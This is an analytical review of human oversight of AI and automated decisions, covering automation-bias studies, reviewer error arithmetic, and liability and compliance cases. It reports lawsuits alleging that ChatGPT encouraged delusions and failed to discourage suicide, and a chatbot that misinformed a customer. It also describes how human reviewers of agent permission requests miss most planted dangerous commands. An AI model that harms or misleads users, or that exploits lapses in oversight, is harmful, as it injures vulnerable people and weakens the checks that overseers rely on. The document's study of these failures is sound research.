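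*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These figures don't include unaided reading, so part of each gap may be due to correct suggestions improving accuracy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports another simulated study, of 223 health professionals, in which wrong advice reduced accuracy below the unaided level.

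Effort also affects whether people correct a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels. They were less likely to fix a wrong suggestion if fixing it took extra work, or if they already thought well of AI. Providers can reduce that extra work. Software encourages agreement if approving a recommendation takes one click but overriding it requires filling in a form with six fields.

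But people also reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. Participants made an identification, saw advice that contradicted it, and could then change their answer. They switched to follow wrong advice in 3.9% of cases in one sample and 9.0% in the other, and in both samples they more often made the opposite mistake of refusing to switch when the advice was right. Participants had already chosen an answer, which probably made them more likely to reject advice than a caseworker who sees the recommendation first. Whether the screen shows her the recommendation before or after she makes her own judgment could therefore change which of the two mistakes she makes.

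The overseer may also have biases. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each professional made 12 choices between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to pay back, and the professionals earned more if they chose well. About a third of the professionals had no AI, another third had a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" model that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

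Gaudeul and colleagues report in a conference abstract that participants followed the generic and fair models equally often, in 55% of cases. Someone who ignored the advice would match it about half the time when choosing between two people, so participants were hardly following it blindly. Still, the generic model made their choices more discriminatory. The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, and participants overrode it to suit their own preferences, which tended to favour their compatriots. They put the company's interests ahead of fairness when the two conflicted.

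The experiment came close to testing Article 14, which requires providers to enable overseers to be aware of a system's limitations. The researchers told participants with the generic model that it took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. This awareness did not make them more selective, and they followed the model as often as the other participants followed the fair one.

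Explanations are the usual remedy for automation bias, but their record is mixed. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they do not consistently reduce the bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. In an experiment described in The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, people kept following a poor algorithm even after learning how it worked. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (November 2026) reports more encouraging results for fairness explanations in a parole experiment. However, it measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI, so a person who agreed only when the AI was right would also score high.

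The largest summary of experiments, the 2024 meta-analysis *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to lower the result when the AI was better. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and models have improved greatly since, so there are probably many more tasks now where the AI is better.

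Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulations. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes research on oversight for consisting mostly of artificial checking tasks and conceptual arguments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found no sign that doctors simply adopted the chatbot's content, since a classifier could barely tell their notes from those of doctors without it. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show how the doctors would have responded if the chatbot had been confidently wrong.

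### What a reviewer adds to 10,000 decisions

Suppose the benefits software decides 10,000 claims and gets 500 wrong. The caseworker reviews all 10,000 decisions. She catches 40% of the errors, which is 200, and misses 300. She also wrongly overturns 2% of the 9,500 correct decisions, which is 190. That leaves 300 + 190 = 490 errors, ten fewer than without her review.

| Arrangement | Errors missed | Correct decisions spoiled | Total errors |
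|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Reviewer catches 40%, spoils 2% | 300 | 190 | 490 |
| Catches 50%, spoils 2% | 250 | 190 | 440 |
| Catches 40%, spoils 1% | 300 | 95 | 395 |
| Catches 80%, spoils 2% | 100 | 190 | 290 |
| Original reviewer, only 2,000 flagged claims | 340 | 32 | 372 |
| Better software (250 errors), original reviewer | 150 | 195 | 345 |
| Better software, no reviewer | 250 | 0 | 250 |

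There are 19 times as many correct decisions as wrong ones, so lowering the rate at which the overseer spoils correct decisions by one percentage point prevents 95 errors, while raising her catch rate by one point prevents five. She would have to catch 78% of the errors to do as much good as she would by never spoiling a correct decision. But she spoils only 2% of correct decisions. If she stopped spoiling any, the 300 errors she misses would remain, and only a better catch rate could reduce those.

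The last two rows are the uncomfortable ones. If the provider halves the software's error rate and the caseworker stays the same, she makes the results worse. In general, a reviewer who catches a share *c* of errors and spoils a share *w* of correct decisions helps only if the system's error rate is above

*w* / (*c* + *w*)

which for her is 0.02 / 0.42, or about 4.8%. The original software was wrong 5% of the time, barely above that line. The formula also makes sense of the meta-analysis, since the better the AI gets, the better the person has to be to add anything.

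Whether a second reviewer reduces errors depends on how the two reviewers' judgments are combined. Suppose a colleague with the same abilities independently reviews every claim. If either reviewer can overturn a decision, they catch 64% of the errors but also overturn nearly 4% of the correct decisions, and the total number of wrong decisions rises to 556. If both must agree, they catch only 16% of the errors but overturn almost no correct decisions, and the total falls to 424. The Act's rule for biometric matches works the first way, since one reviewer's doubt is enough to block action. That makes sense where a false match could put an innocent person in jail and a missed match often does much less harm.

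A more practical change is to send the caseworker only the claims most likely to be wrong. In the table, the software flags 2,000 claims that contain 400 of the 500 errors. She does a fifth of the work, and the total drops to 372 even if she is no more careful than before. If the extra time raises her catch rate on those claims to 60%, the total drops to 292.

The weakness of this arrangement is that nobody sees the 100 errors in the unflagged pile. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of the US food benefit programme, suggests that checking some unflagged cases can help more than correcting every flagged error. When reviewers looked only at AI flags and corrected every real error among them, 21 jurisdictions reached the target error rate. When the office combined flags with ordinary review, which included some unflagged cases, 24 reached it even if reviewers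 corrected only 60% of the flagged errors.

### When there is too much to review

The calculation holds the caseworker's catch rate fixed, but that rate probably falls as the caseworker has more to review. Software companies have gone furthest in giving people more AI output to review, since AI now writes much of their code and people are supposed to check it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. The company took until the tenth month to reach the target. By then AI had written about 90% of the pull requests, and their total number had grown 3.1-fold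 while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold.

The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Given the growth in volume, these figures imply that roughly nine times as many pull requests went without human review as before. They also imply that people commented on more pull requests than ever. The shares fell because the number of pull requests grew faster than the number people reviewed or commented on.

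The quality measures barely changed. The share of changes that developers later reverted even fell slightly, and AI-written changes did not lead to more bug fixes soon afterwards. Human comments may never have caught many serious defects, or the automated reviewers may have caught the same ones. He and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right, and they warn that counting reverts misses slow damage, such as code that nobody understands any more. The study is good evidence that review becomes less thorough as the volume of changes grows, but much weaker evidence about the effects of that decline. It also covers only one company, which had an unlimited budget for AI tools.

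The decline in review varies across the industry. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traces of AI, but the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with traces. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a small number of very prolific people account for it.

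AI agents also give people many requests to review, because they ask for permission before they run commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% of the commands were safe, so the company tested reviewers directly. It had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while an automated classifier blocked 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

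Anthropic was arguing for replacing the requests with the classifier, and testers in a practice environment have less to lose than developers working on their own code. The experiment also counted only dangerous commands, so it didn't measure how often either would block a safe one. Even so, the gap between 14% and 89% is large enough to allow for such problems.

The figures also show that a person adds little behind a good filter. The classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers blocked six of them, or about 5%. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have blocked about 16. People apparently tended to miss the same commands the classifier missed, so multiplying the two miss rates would underestimate the share of dangerous commands that get past both.

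Users behave differently when the agent shows them a plan for the whole task, rejecting 39% of plans. Plans come up less often and concern what the user wants, which she knows better than the agent does. This fits the pattern in the meta-analysis and is a reason to focus human attention on a few decisions about purpose and scope. Auditing reviewers who almost never say no, as the Singapore framework advises, would help identify the requests that aren't worth asking about.

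### The case for keeping a person

The calculation counts all errors equally, but the best argument for oversight is that some errors are much worse than others. Suppose one decision in the 10,000 is a disaster as bad as 1,000 ordinary errors, such as a fault that would wrongly evict everyone in a building. A caseworker with a 40% chance of catching it prevents the equivalent of 400 ordinary errors on average, which far outweighs the 190 decisions she spoils. If her chance is 5%, like that of the testers late in a session, the argument fails because she prevents the equivalent of only 50.

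Whether an overseer can correct a system depends partly on how conspicuous its errors are. The Parliament Magazine mentions safety operators who took over when a self-driving car got into danger, and child welfare workers who corrected erroneous algorithmic advice. A safety operator can see a crash coming, but a caseworker would need totals and trends to find a benefits fault spread across thousands of plausible letters.

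Another argument is that people have a right to be heard. The GDPR lets people subject to certain automated decisions demand human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome. Based on a case study of credit lending, HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, similarly considers human judgement indispensable in ambiguous cases there. If the software has only last month's payslip, a claimant can still tell a caseworker that she lost her job last week.

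Appeals also use a reviewer's time efficiently. Suppose 400 claimants appeal and 120 of them are right. The same caseworker, who corrects 40% of wrong decisions and spoils 2% of correct ones, would fix 48 errors and spoil about six correct decisions. That is a net gain of 42 from 400 reviews, compared with ten from 10,000, without counting the new evidence that claimants bring. Appeals do miss people who are too ill or too discouraged to write in, and people don't appeal against payments they shouldn't have received, so an office would still have to check samples of both kinds of case.

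The argument from legitimacy is weaker, because legitimacy can also be a reason against human oversight. Green's second objection was that a human signature makes a bad system look acceptable, and a claimant who gets 90 seconds of a caseworker's attention has not really been heard. The caseworker may also be blamed for errors she had no realistic chance of catching. Green proposed that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, then submit the justification and the evidence to democratic review. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends this institutional oversight as a better model for the Act.

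An office can get such evidence by planting errors. The office takes claims that experts have already decided, changes some of the recommendations to wrong ones, mixes these claims into the caseworker's queue, and removes them before they affect anyone. AESIA's guide lists "forced error" among its awareness measures. If the caseworker caught 40 of 100 planted errors, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way, small enough to distinguish her from the testers who blocked 14%.

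Her rate of overturning correct decisions is harder to measure because it is so low. If she overturns 20 of 1,000 correct decisions, the true rate could be from about 1.3% to 3.1%, and the year's total from roughly 420 to 590 errors. The office couldn't tell whether she was helping. Even 10,000 test cases might not be enough, since the observed rate of 2% is so close to her break-even rate of 2.1%. The office would learn more by testing her on appeals and flagged claims, where the expected benefit is large enough to detect.

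## Who answers when a system causes harm?

Suppose a hospital's triage model ranks a six-year-old with sepsis as non-urgent, the nurse on duty accepts the ranking, and the child suffers lasting kidney damage. The company that built the model, the hospital that bought it and the nurse can each say that one of the others was responsible. A court can often find someone to compensate the child, but it is harder to say whether anyone deserves blame. Philosophers have argued for two decades about whether learning machines cause harms for which nobody is to blame.

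### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gave the problem its name. Matthias argues from the principle that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives. For ordinary machines, this principle is enough to determine who is responsible. The manual describes what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it takes over both control and responsibility. If the machine behaves differently, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. For example, someone who burns down his house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

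A manufacturer cannot write a manual for behaviour that a machine learns after it is sold. Matthias imagines a lift that keeps adjusting to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings. A system that learns by trial and error also has to make errors, so its programmer must allow them. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that for some harms it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

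In a footnote, Matthias concedes that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but he sets this aside as a different point. It may be the best objection to his argument, and it is arguably the main point, since the manufacturer knew that lifts of this type would sometimes strand people and sold them anyway. Elsewhere he replies that a statistic, such as 97% of lifts running close to their best, is no guarantee against errors. That is true, but people still blame a driver who speeds past a school for taking the risk, even though she can't know which child will run into the road.

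He also treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of the paper. Control may be necessary for blame, but the law has long made some people, such as the keepers of dangerous animals, pay for harm they could not control. His argument applies best to systems that keep learning in use. If the triage model stays fixed between updates, the company can at least test the exact version the hospital will run, though not on every patient.

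### Many hands

In other cases, responsibility is hard to assign because many people contributed to the harm. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described this "problem of many hands" in 1996 as one of four barriers to accountability in computing (recounted in Elish, 2019, *Moral Crumple Zones*). The other three are that people accept bugs, that they blame the computer, and that companies own software without accepting liability for it. Her example of many hands was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. So many programmers and executives had worked on it that the key individuals' responsibility was hard to see.

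In the triage case, a supplier might have mislabelled some children's records, an engineer might have skipped a test to meet a deadline, and a manager might have approved the release without asking about children. Each would have done something slightly wrong. Unlike in Matthias's gap, responsibility exists here, and good records can help people trace it.

Companies may not know who is responsible for an AI system even before anything goes wrong. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people in Ireland and the UK whose companies use AI in their core business. Ten wanted clearer lines of responsibility, and ten said they had to take their suppliers' compliance on faith. Only three described the provider or product developer as the one accountable for the system. The researchers found the interviewees through their own contacts, so the results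 are weak evidence about industry as a whole.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a failure they had limited control over. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, and managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident.

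Her second case, the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people, shows how a technical requirement can create a crumple zone. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If a confusing handover then causes an accident, the autopilot has met its requirement, so only the pilot can be found to have failed. An oversight requirement satisfied by a stop button alone could put a nurse or a caseworker in the same position, because any harm would count as their failure to press it.

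In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona with her bicycle. The software had misclassified her, and Uber's system disabled the car's built-in automatic braking while it was driving. Within days the local police chief suggested that Uber would probably not be at fault. Prosecutors later declined to charge the company, while the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver had been looking at her phone, so she was partly to blame. The complaint is that it was disproportionate for her alone to face criminal charges for a crash that Uber's engineers had helped to cause.

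Elish does not think every automated system has a crumple zone. In the Therac-25 accidents, the technicians could not see the malfunction, and by the time the press reported it, months of inquiry had already pointed to the manufacturer. She writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability.

### Assigning responsibility in advance

One reply to Matthias is that whether a responsibility gap appears depends on the practices people choose, not on the technology alone. The philosopher Deborah Johnson argued this in a 2015 article, *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*. The hospital could appoint a medical director who answers for the triage model's errors, even those she could not have foreseen. The accountable role in draft EN 18286 does part of this for providers.

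Such an appointment settles who must explain the error and who must see that the child receives compensation. It does less to settle who is to blame, because agreeing to answer for a mistake is not the same as making one. It can also create a crumple zone. If the director cannot see the model's error rates or switch it off, the hospital has only chosen in advance who will take the blame for errors that person had no means to prevent.

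Those who claim there is a real gap in blame need a case in which somebody ought to be blamed, yet nobody who built, sold, bought or kept using the system acted wrongly given what they could have known. An accident without a wrongdoer is not enough, because medicines can also have side effects that nobody could have foreseen. Those who think assigning responsibility to someone closes the gap have to show that this person had the information, time and authority to prevent the harm, or at least knowingly accepted the risk. An organisation can choose to arrange this. True gaps in blame are therefore probably rare, and the more common problem is that responsibility is hidden or falls on the wrong person.

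### Fault and strict liability

Under *fault-based liability*, an injured person must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. *Strict liability* applies regardless of how careful the defendant was, but in a product claim the claimant must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand proposed a test under which a party is negligent if it failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose the company could have spent €300,000 on better data about children, which would have removed a 10% chance of a €2 million injury. The expected loss is €200,000, so the company was not negligent and the child receives nothing. Under a fully strict rule, the company pays the €2 million. It has no financial reason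 to buy the data under either rule, since €300,000 is more than €200,000, so in this example the strict rule changes only who bears the loss.

Strict liability encourages more care when carelessness is hard to prove. The family of a child harmed by a system does not have to find out which engineer skipped a test, so strict liability is a good legal answer to the problem of many hands.

Product liability is not fully strict, however, because "defective" needs a definition. Florida courts use two tests. Under the first, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. Under the second, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, which brings back something close to Hand's comparison. Neither test clearly settles whether a triage model is defective if it misses 5% of urgent patients when nurses working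 alone miss 8%.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (EU 2024/2853) replaces a strict liability law from 1985. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that go on the market after that date. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company, although national judges must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

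It was unclear under the 1985 law whether software was a product. The new directive explicitly covers software, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. The developer counts as the manufacturer, as does anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control. The hospital could therefore face a claim as a manufacturer if its own engineers substantially modified the triage model.

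The directive also addresses the problem Matthias raised. Courts must consider a product's ability to learn after sale when deciding whether it is defective, and according to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm. The executive in his example would still receive no compensation, because the directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not purely financial losses. It does not cover discrimination either. Of the people harmed by the systems discussed so far, it helps the victims of the triage model, but not job applicants rejected by a hiring filter or tenants wrongly refused benefits.

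The family must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once they have presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court must also presume some of the missing elements, unless the company proves otherwise:

| What the family shows | What the court presumes |
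|---|---|
| The company did not disclose the evidence it had to | The model was defective |
| The model broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The model was defective |
| The model obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use | The model was defective |
| The model was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both |

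The presumption about safety rules should become more useful once the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply, because a breach of them could trigger it. Until then, the family would have to rely on other rules, such as those on medical devices.

A version of the responsibility gap remains in one defence, which lets a manufacturer escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This is hard to prove, because the test is the best knowledge available, not what the company knew. Member states may also remove the defence in some cases. But a company would try it when a new kind of model fails unexpectedly.

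In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to cover fault-based claims, which could have included discrimination claims. The directive would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and did so later that year. A rejected job applicant therefore depends on national liability rules and on discrimination law, which shifts the burden of proof once she has established facts that suggest discrimination. In the US Congress, a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

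### Chatbots and a hiring platform

*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, is the simplest of the best-known cases. The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada denied that it was liable for what the chatbot said. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected the idea. It held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, but under its reasoning a company is responsible for its chatbot just as it is for its website.

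*Mobley v. Workday* concerns which company is liable when hiring software discriminates. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its hiring tools discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026). Workday did not employ him or decide to hire anyone, but in 2024 the judge held that it could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated the job of rejecting candidates to it. If this theory holds, a vendor and an employer can both be liable, and neither can avoid liability just by blaming the other.

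In June 2026, the judge again refused to dismiss claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Workday has also argued that California's civil rights laws do not apply in the case. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge called this argument "odd" for a Californian company because it would seem to expose Workday to the laws of every state and country instead. These rulings concern whether the case may continue, and no court has found that the software discriminated.

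The claims in the state suits against OpenAI are also unproven. Eight state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections". A claim that the company misled the public depends largely on what it knew and promised, so it may be easier to prove than a claim that a conversation caused a particular death.

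### The Autopilot verdict

*Benavides v. Tesla* has gone furthest in dividing responsibility between a company and the person supervising its system. In April 2019 George McGee was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, on a rural road in Florida when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction at 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. A bystander has not read the manual or agreed to watch the road, and, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, this was the first such case in which the victim was not the one using the system.

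McGee admitted that he hadn't been looking, that it was his job to notice the stop sign, and that nothing had prevented him from stopping. Tesla argued that he was therefore the only cause. Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida rejected this argument in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) because an injury can have several legal causes. A jury could find that Autopilot's design made drivers complacent, and that Tesla should not have let them use it on roads it wasn't designed for.

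Tesla also had records of McGee misusing Autopilot. In three months, he had 23 "strikeouts", in which the car withdrew Autopilot because he was not paying attention. He would often pull over, put the car in park, and then resume driving with Autopilot on. Tesla did not give him more training or significantly restrict his access. This is close to the opposite of good accountability, because the company had the information and the power to act while the driver had the formal responsibility.

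In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and assigned most of the responsibility to McGee, who had settled with the plaintiffs. Tesla owes $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Punitive damages, which require more than a defect, make up more than four-fifths of that total. Tesla argues that it showed no reckless disregard for life and that carmakers don't insure everyone against reckless drivers. Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026.

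The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists Tesla's appeal as pending. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That cap would be about $128 million.

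Few Autopilot cases reach a jury. In September 2026, Tesla settled a suit over a Californian driver who died when his car hit a parked fire engine, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). The judge had earlier called the name "Autopilot" misleading and let a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation proceed. Tesla will compensate the family on confidential terms, but no jury will decide whether it was at fault. A company that settles can therefore face consequences for harm without publicly explaining what happened.

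### Logs and documents as evidence

The evidence in the Benavides case included a "collision snapshot", a record of what the car's cameras detected before the crash. The car uploaded it to Tesla within moments and marked its own copy for deletion. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla then told the plaintiffs for years that it didn't have the data, until a hacker working for them recovered it from the car's computer. Judge Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld it deliberately, but ordered the company to pay the costs of retrieving it. Under the EU's new directive, a company that failed to disclose such a record would risk having its product presumed defective.

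The recovered data showed that the car had detected the parked vehicle from about 170 feet away and a pedestrian from about 116 feet. The plaintiffs concluded that the car should have warned McGee or braked, while Tesla concluded that an attentive driver would have had time to react.

At 62 miles an hour a car covers about 91 feet a second, so the Tesla was less than two seconds from the parked vehicle when it detected it. A driver who took a second and a half to react to an alarm would have had only about 34 feet left to brake, and stopping from that speed takes roughly 160. A warning at that point would have come too late to prevent the crash. Immediate automatic braking might just have stopped the car, but the parties disagreed about whether McGee had disabled the emergency brakes by pressing the accelerator. He also admitted that the junction would have been visible for at least 1,000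 feet, or 11 seconds, if he had looked up. The record therefore supports Tesla's point about the driver, and it supports the plaintiffs best if the car could have braked earlier or warned him earlier that the road was ending.

Evidence can also clear a manufacturer. After a later crash killed a 76-year-old woman in her family's home in Texas, US accident investigators found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by fully pressing the accelerator, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. In the earlier crash, McGee had pressed the accelerator by no more than 20%, and at least part of Autopilot had stayed on.

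Documents about risk can also help either side. If the triage company's files record that the model performed poorly for children and that the company released it with a warning, the family can use them to prove that the company knew. If the files show that the company tested the model on thousands of children's cases and found no problem, they are good evidence of care. The AI Act will require this documentation for high-risk systems, and a company that kept fewer records to limit the evidence against it would find it harder to defend itself.

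### Is compliance a defence?

Complying with a standard generally helps a defendant but is not a complete defence. Tesla argued that Autopilot matched the state of the art in 2019 and followed guidance from the Society of Automotive Engineers, under which the driver decides when to use such features. The plaintiffs replied that General Motors already restricted its system to suitable roads, and that US accident investigators had recommended such limits in 2017. Judge Bloom left the dispute to the jury. Business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce now object that the verdict would require carmakers to add features that aren't standard in the industry. But if following common practice were a complete defence, an industry could avoid liability by agreeing to leave out a safeguard.

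Florida law presumes that a product is not defective if it complies with the government safety rules relevant to the harm, but a plaintiff can rebut the presumption. Following an engineering society's guidance does not create this presumption.

The EU directive makes compliance a full defence only if a legal requirement itself caused the defect. A company could hardly make that argument about a voluntary standard. The presumption of conformity doesn't help much either, because it applies to the AI Act and not to product liability. A court must consider relevant safety requirements when deciding what safety people could expect, so meeting them helps a company's case. But following a process standard such as EN 18286 would be weak evidence that the model was safe enough for a six-year-old with sepsis.

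## Do organisations do what the requirements ask?

Researchers who check whether organisations follow trustworthiness requirements usually find little sign that they do. This is weaker evidence of wrongdoing than it sounds, because organisations often decide for themselves whether a requirement covers them and how much to publish about it. The high-risk duties of the EU's AI Act do not apply yet, so the best evidence comes from a New York City law on hiring tools. Most of the other evidence concerns AI companies' voluntary promises.

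### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* lets an employer use an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotions only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool, and tell them which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer generally doesn't have to offer one.

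The auditor calculates the impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.67 complies by publishing that figure. The auditor can't have worked on the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but the employer or vendor chooses and pays the auditor.

The city's rules also let the auditor leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the city's worked example, the only ratio below 0.8 is 0.789, for Native American women, of whom the tool selected 7 out of 17. One more selection would have raised the ratio to about 0.90, so the exception has a good statistical reason, but it also means that the published results tend to omit the smallest groups.

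The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers that autumn, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with jobs open in the city at the time, they found 14 reports and 12 notices. Only 11 employers had published both. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses. The students also didn't apply for jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants.

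A search lasting more than a year had similar results. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) report finding 44 reports, covering 116 audits, by November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, while an industry report had found that over 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. The 98% figure includes a lot of software that only stores applications, which the law doesn't cover.

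### Why a missing notice proves little

The law applies only if the tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. The city's rules narrow this to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. If an employer gives the filter's score and a recruiter's rating equal weight and never uses the score to overrule the recruiter, the law does not apply. Raising the score's weight to 51% would make it apply, even though the software is the same and nobody outside the company can see the weights.

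Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law. They list seven possible reasons. The employer might not use such a tool, might not have heard of the law, might have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or might still be waiting for an auditor. It might also have withheld a finished audit, emailed its notices to applicants, or put everything on a page that the students missed.

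This makes it impossible to calculate a rate of compliance from the students' count. If only 16 of the 267 employers used a tool that the law covers, including the 14 with reports, compliance was nearly 90%. If 200 did, it was 7%.

Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' letters, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but did not use them for jobs in New York, in order to comply. That is a change in conduct that a count of published audits would not show. One employer published an audit with a disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered.

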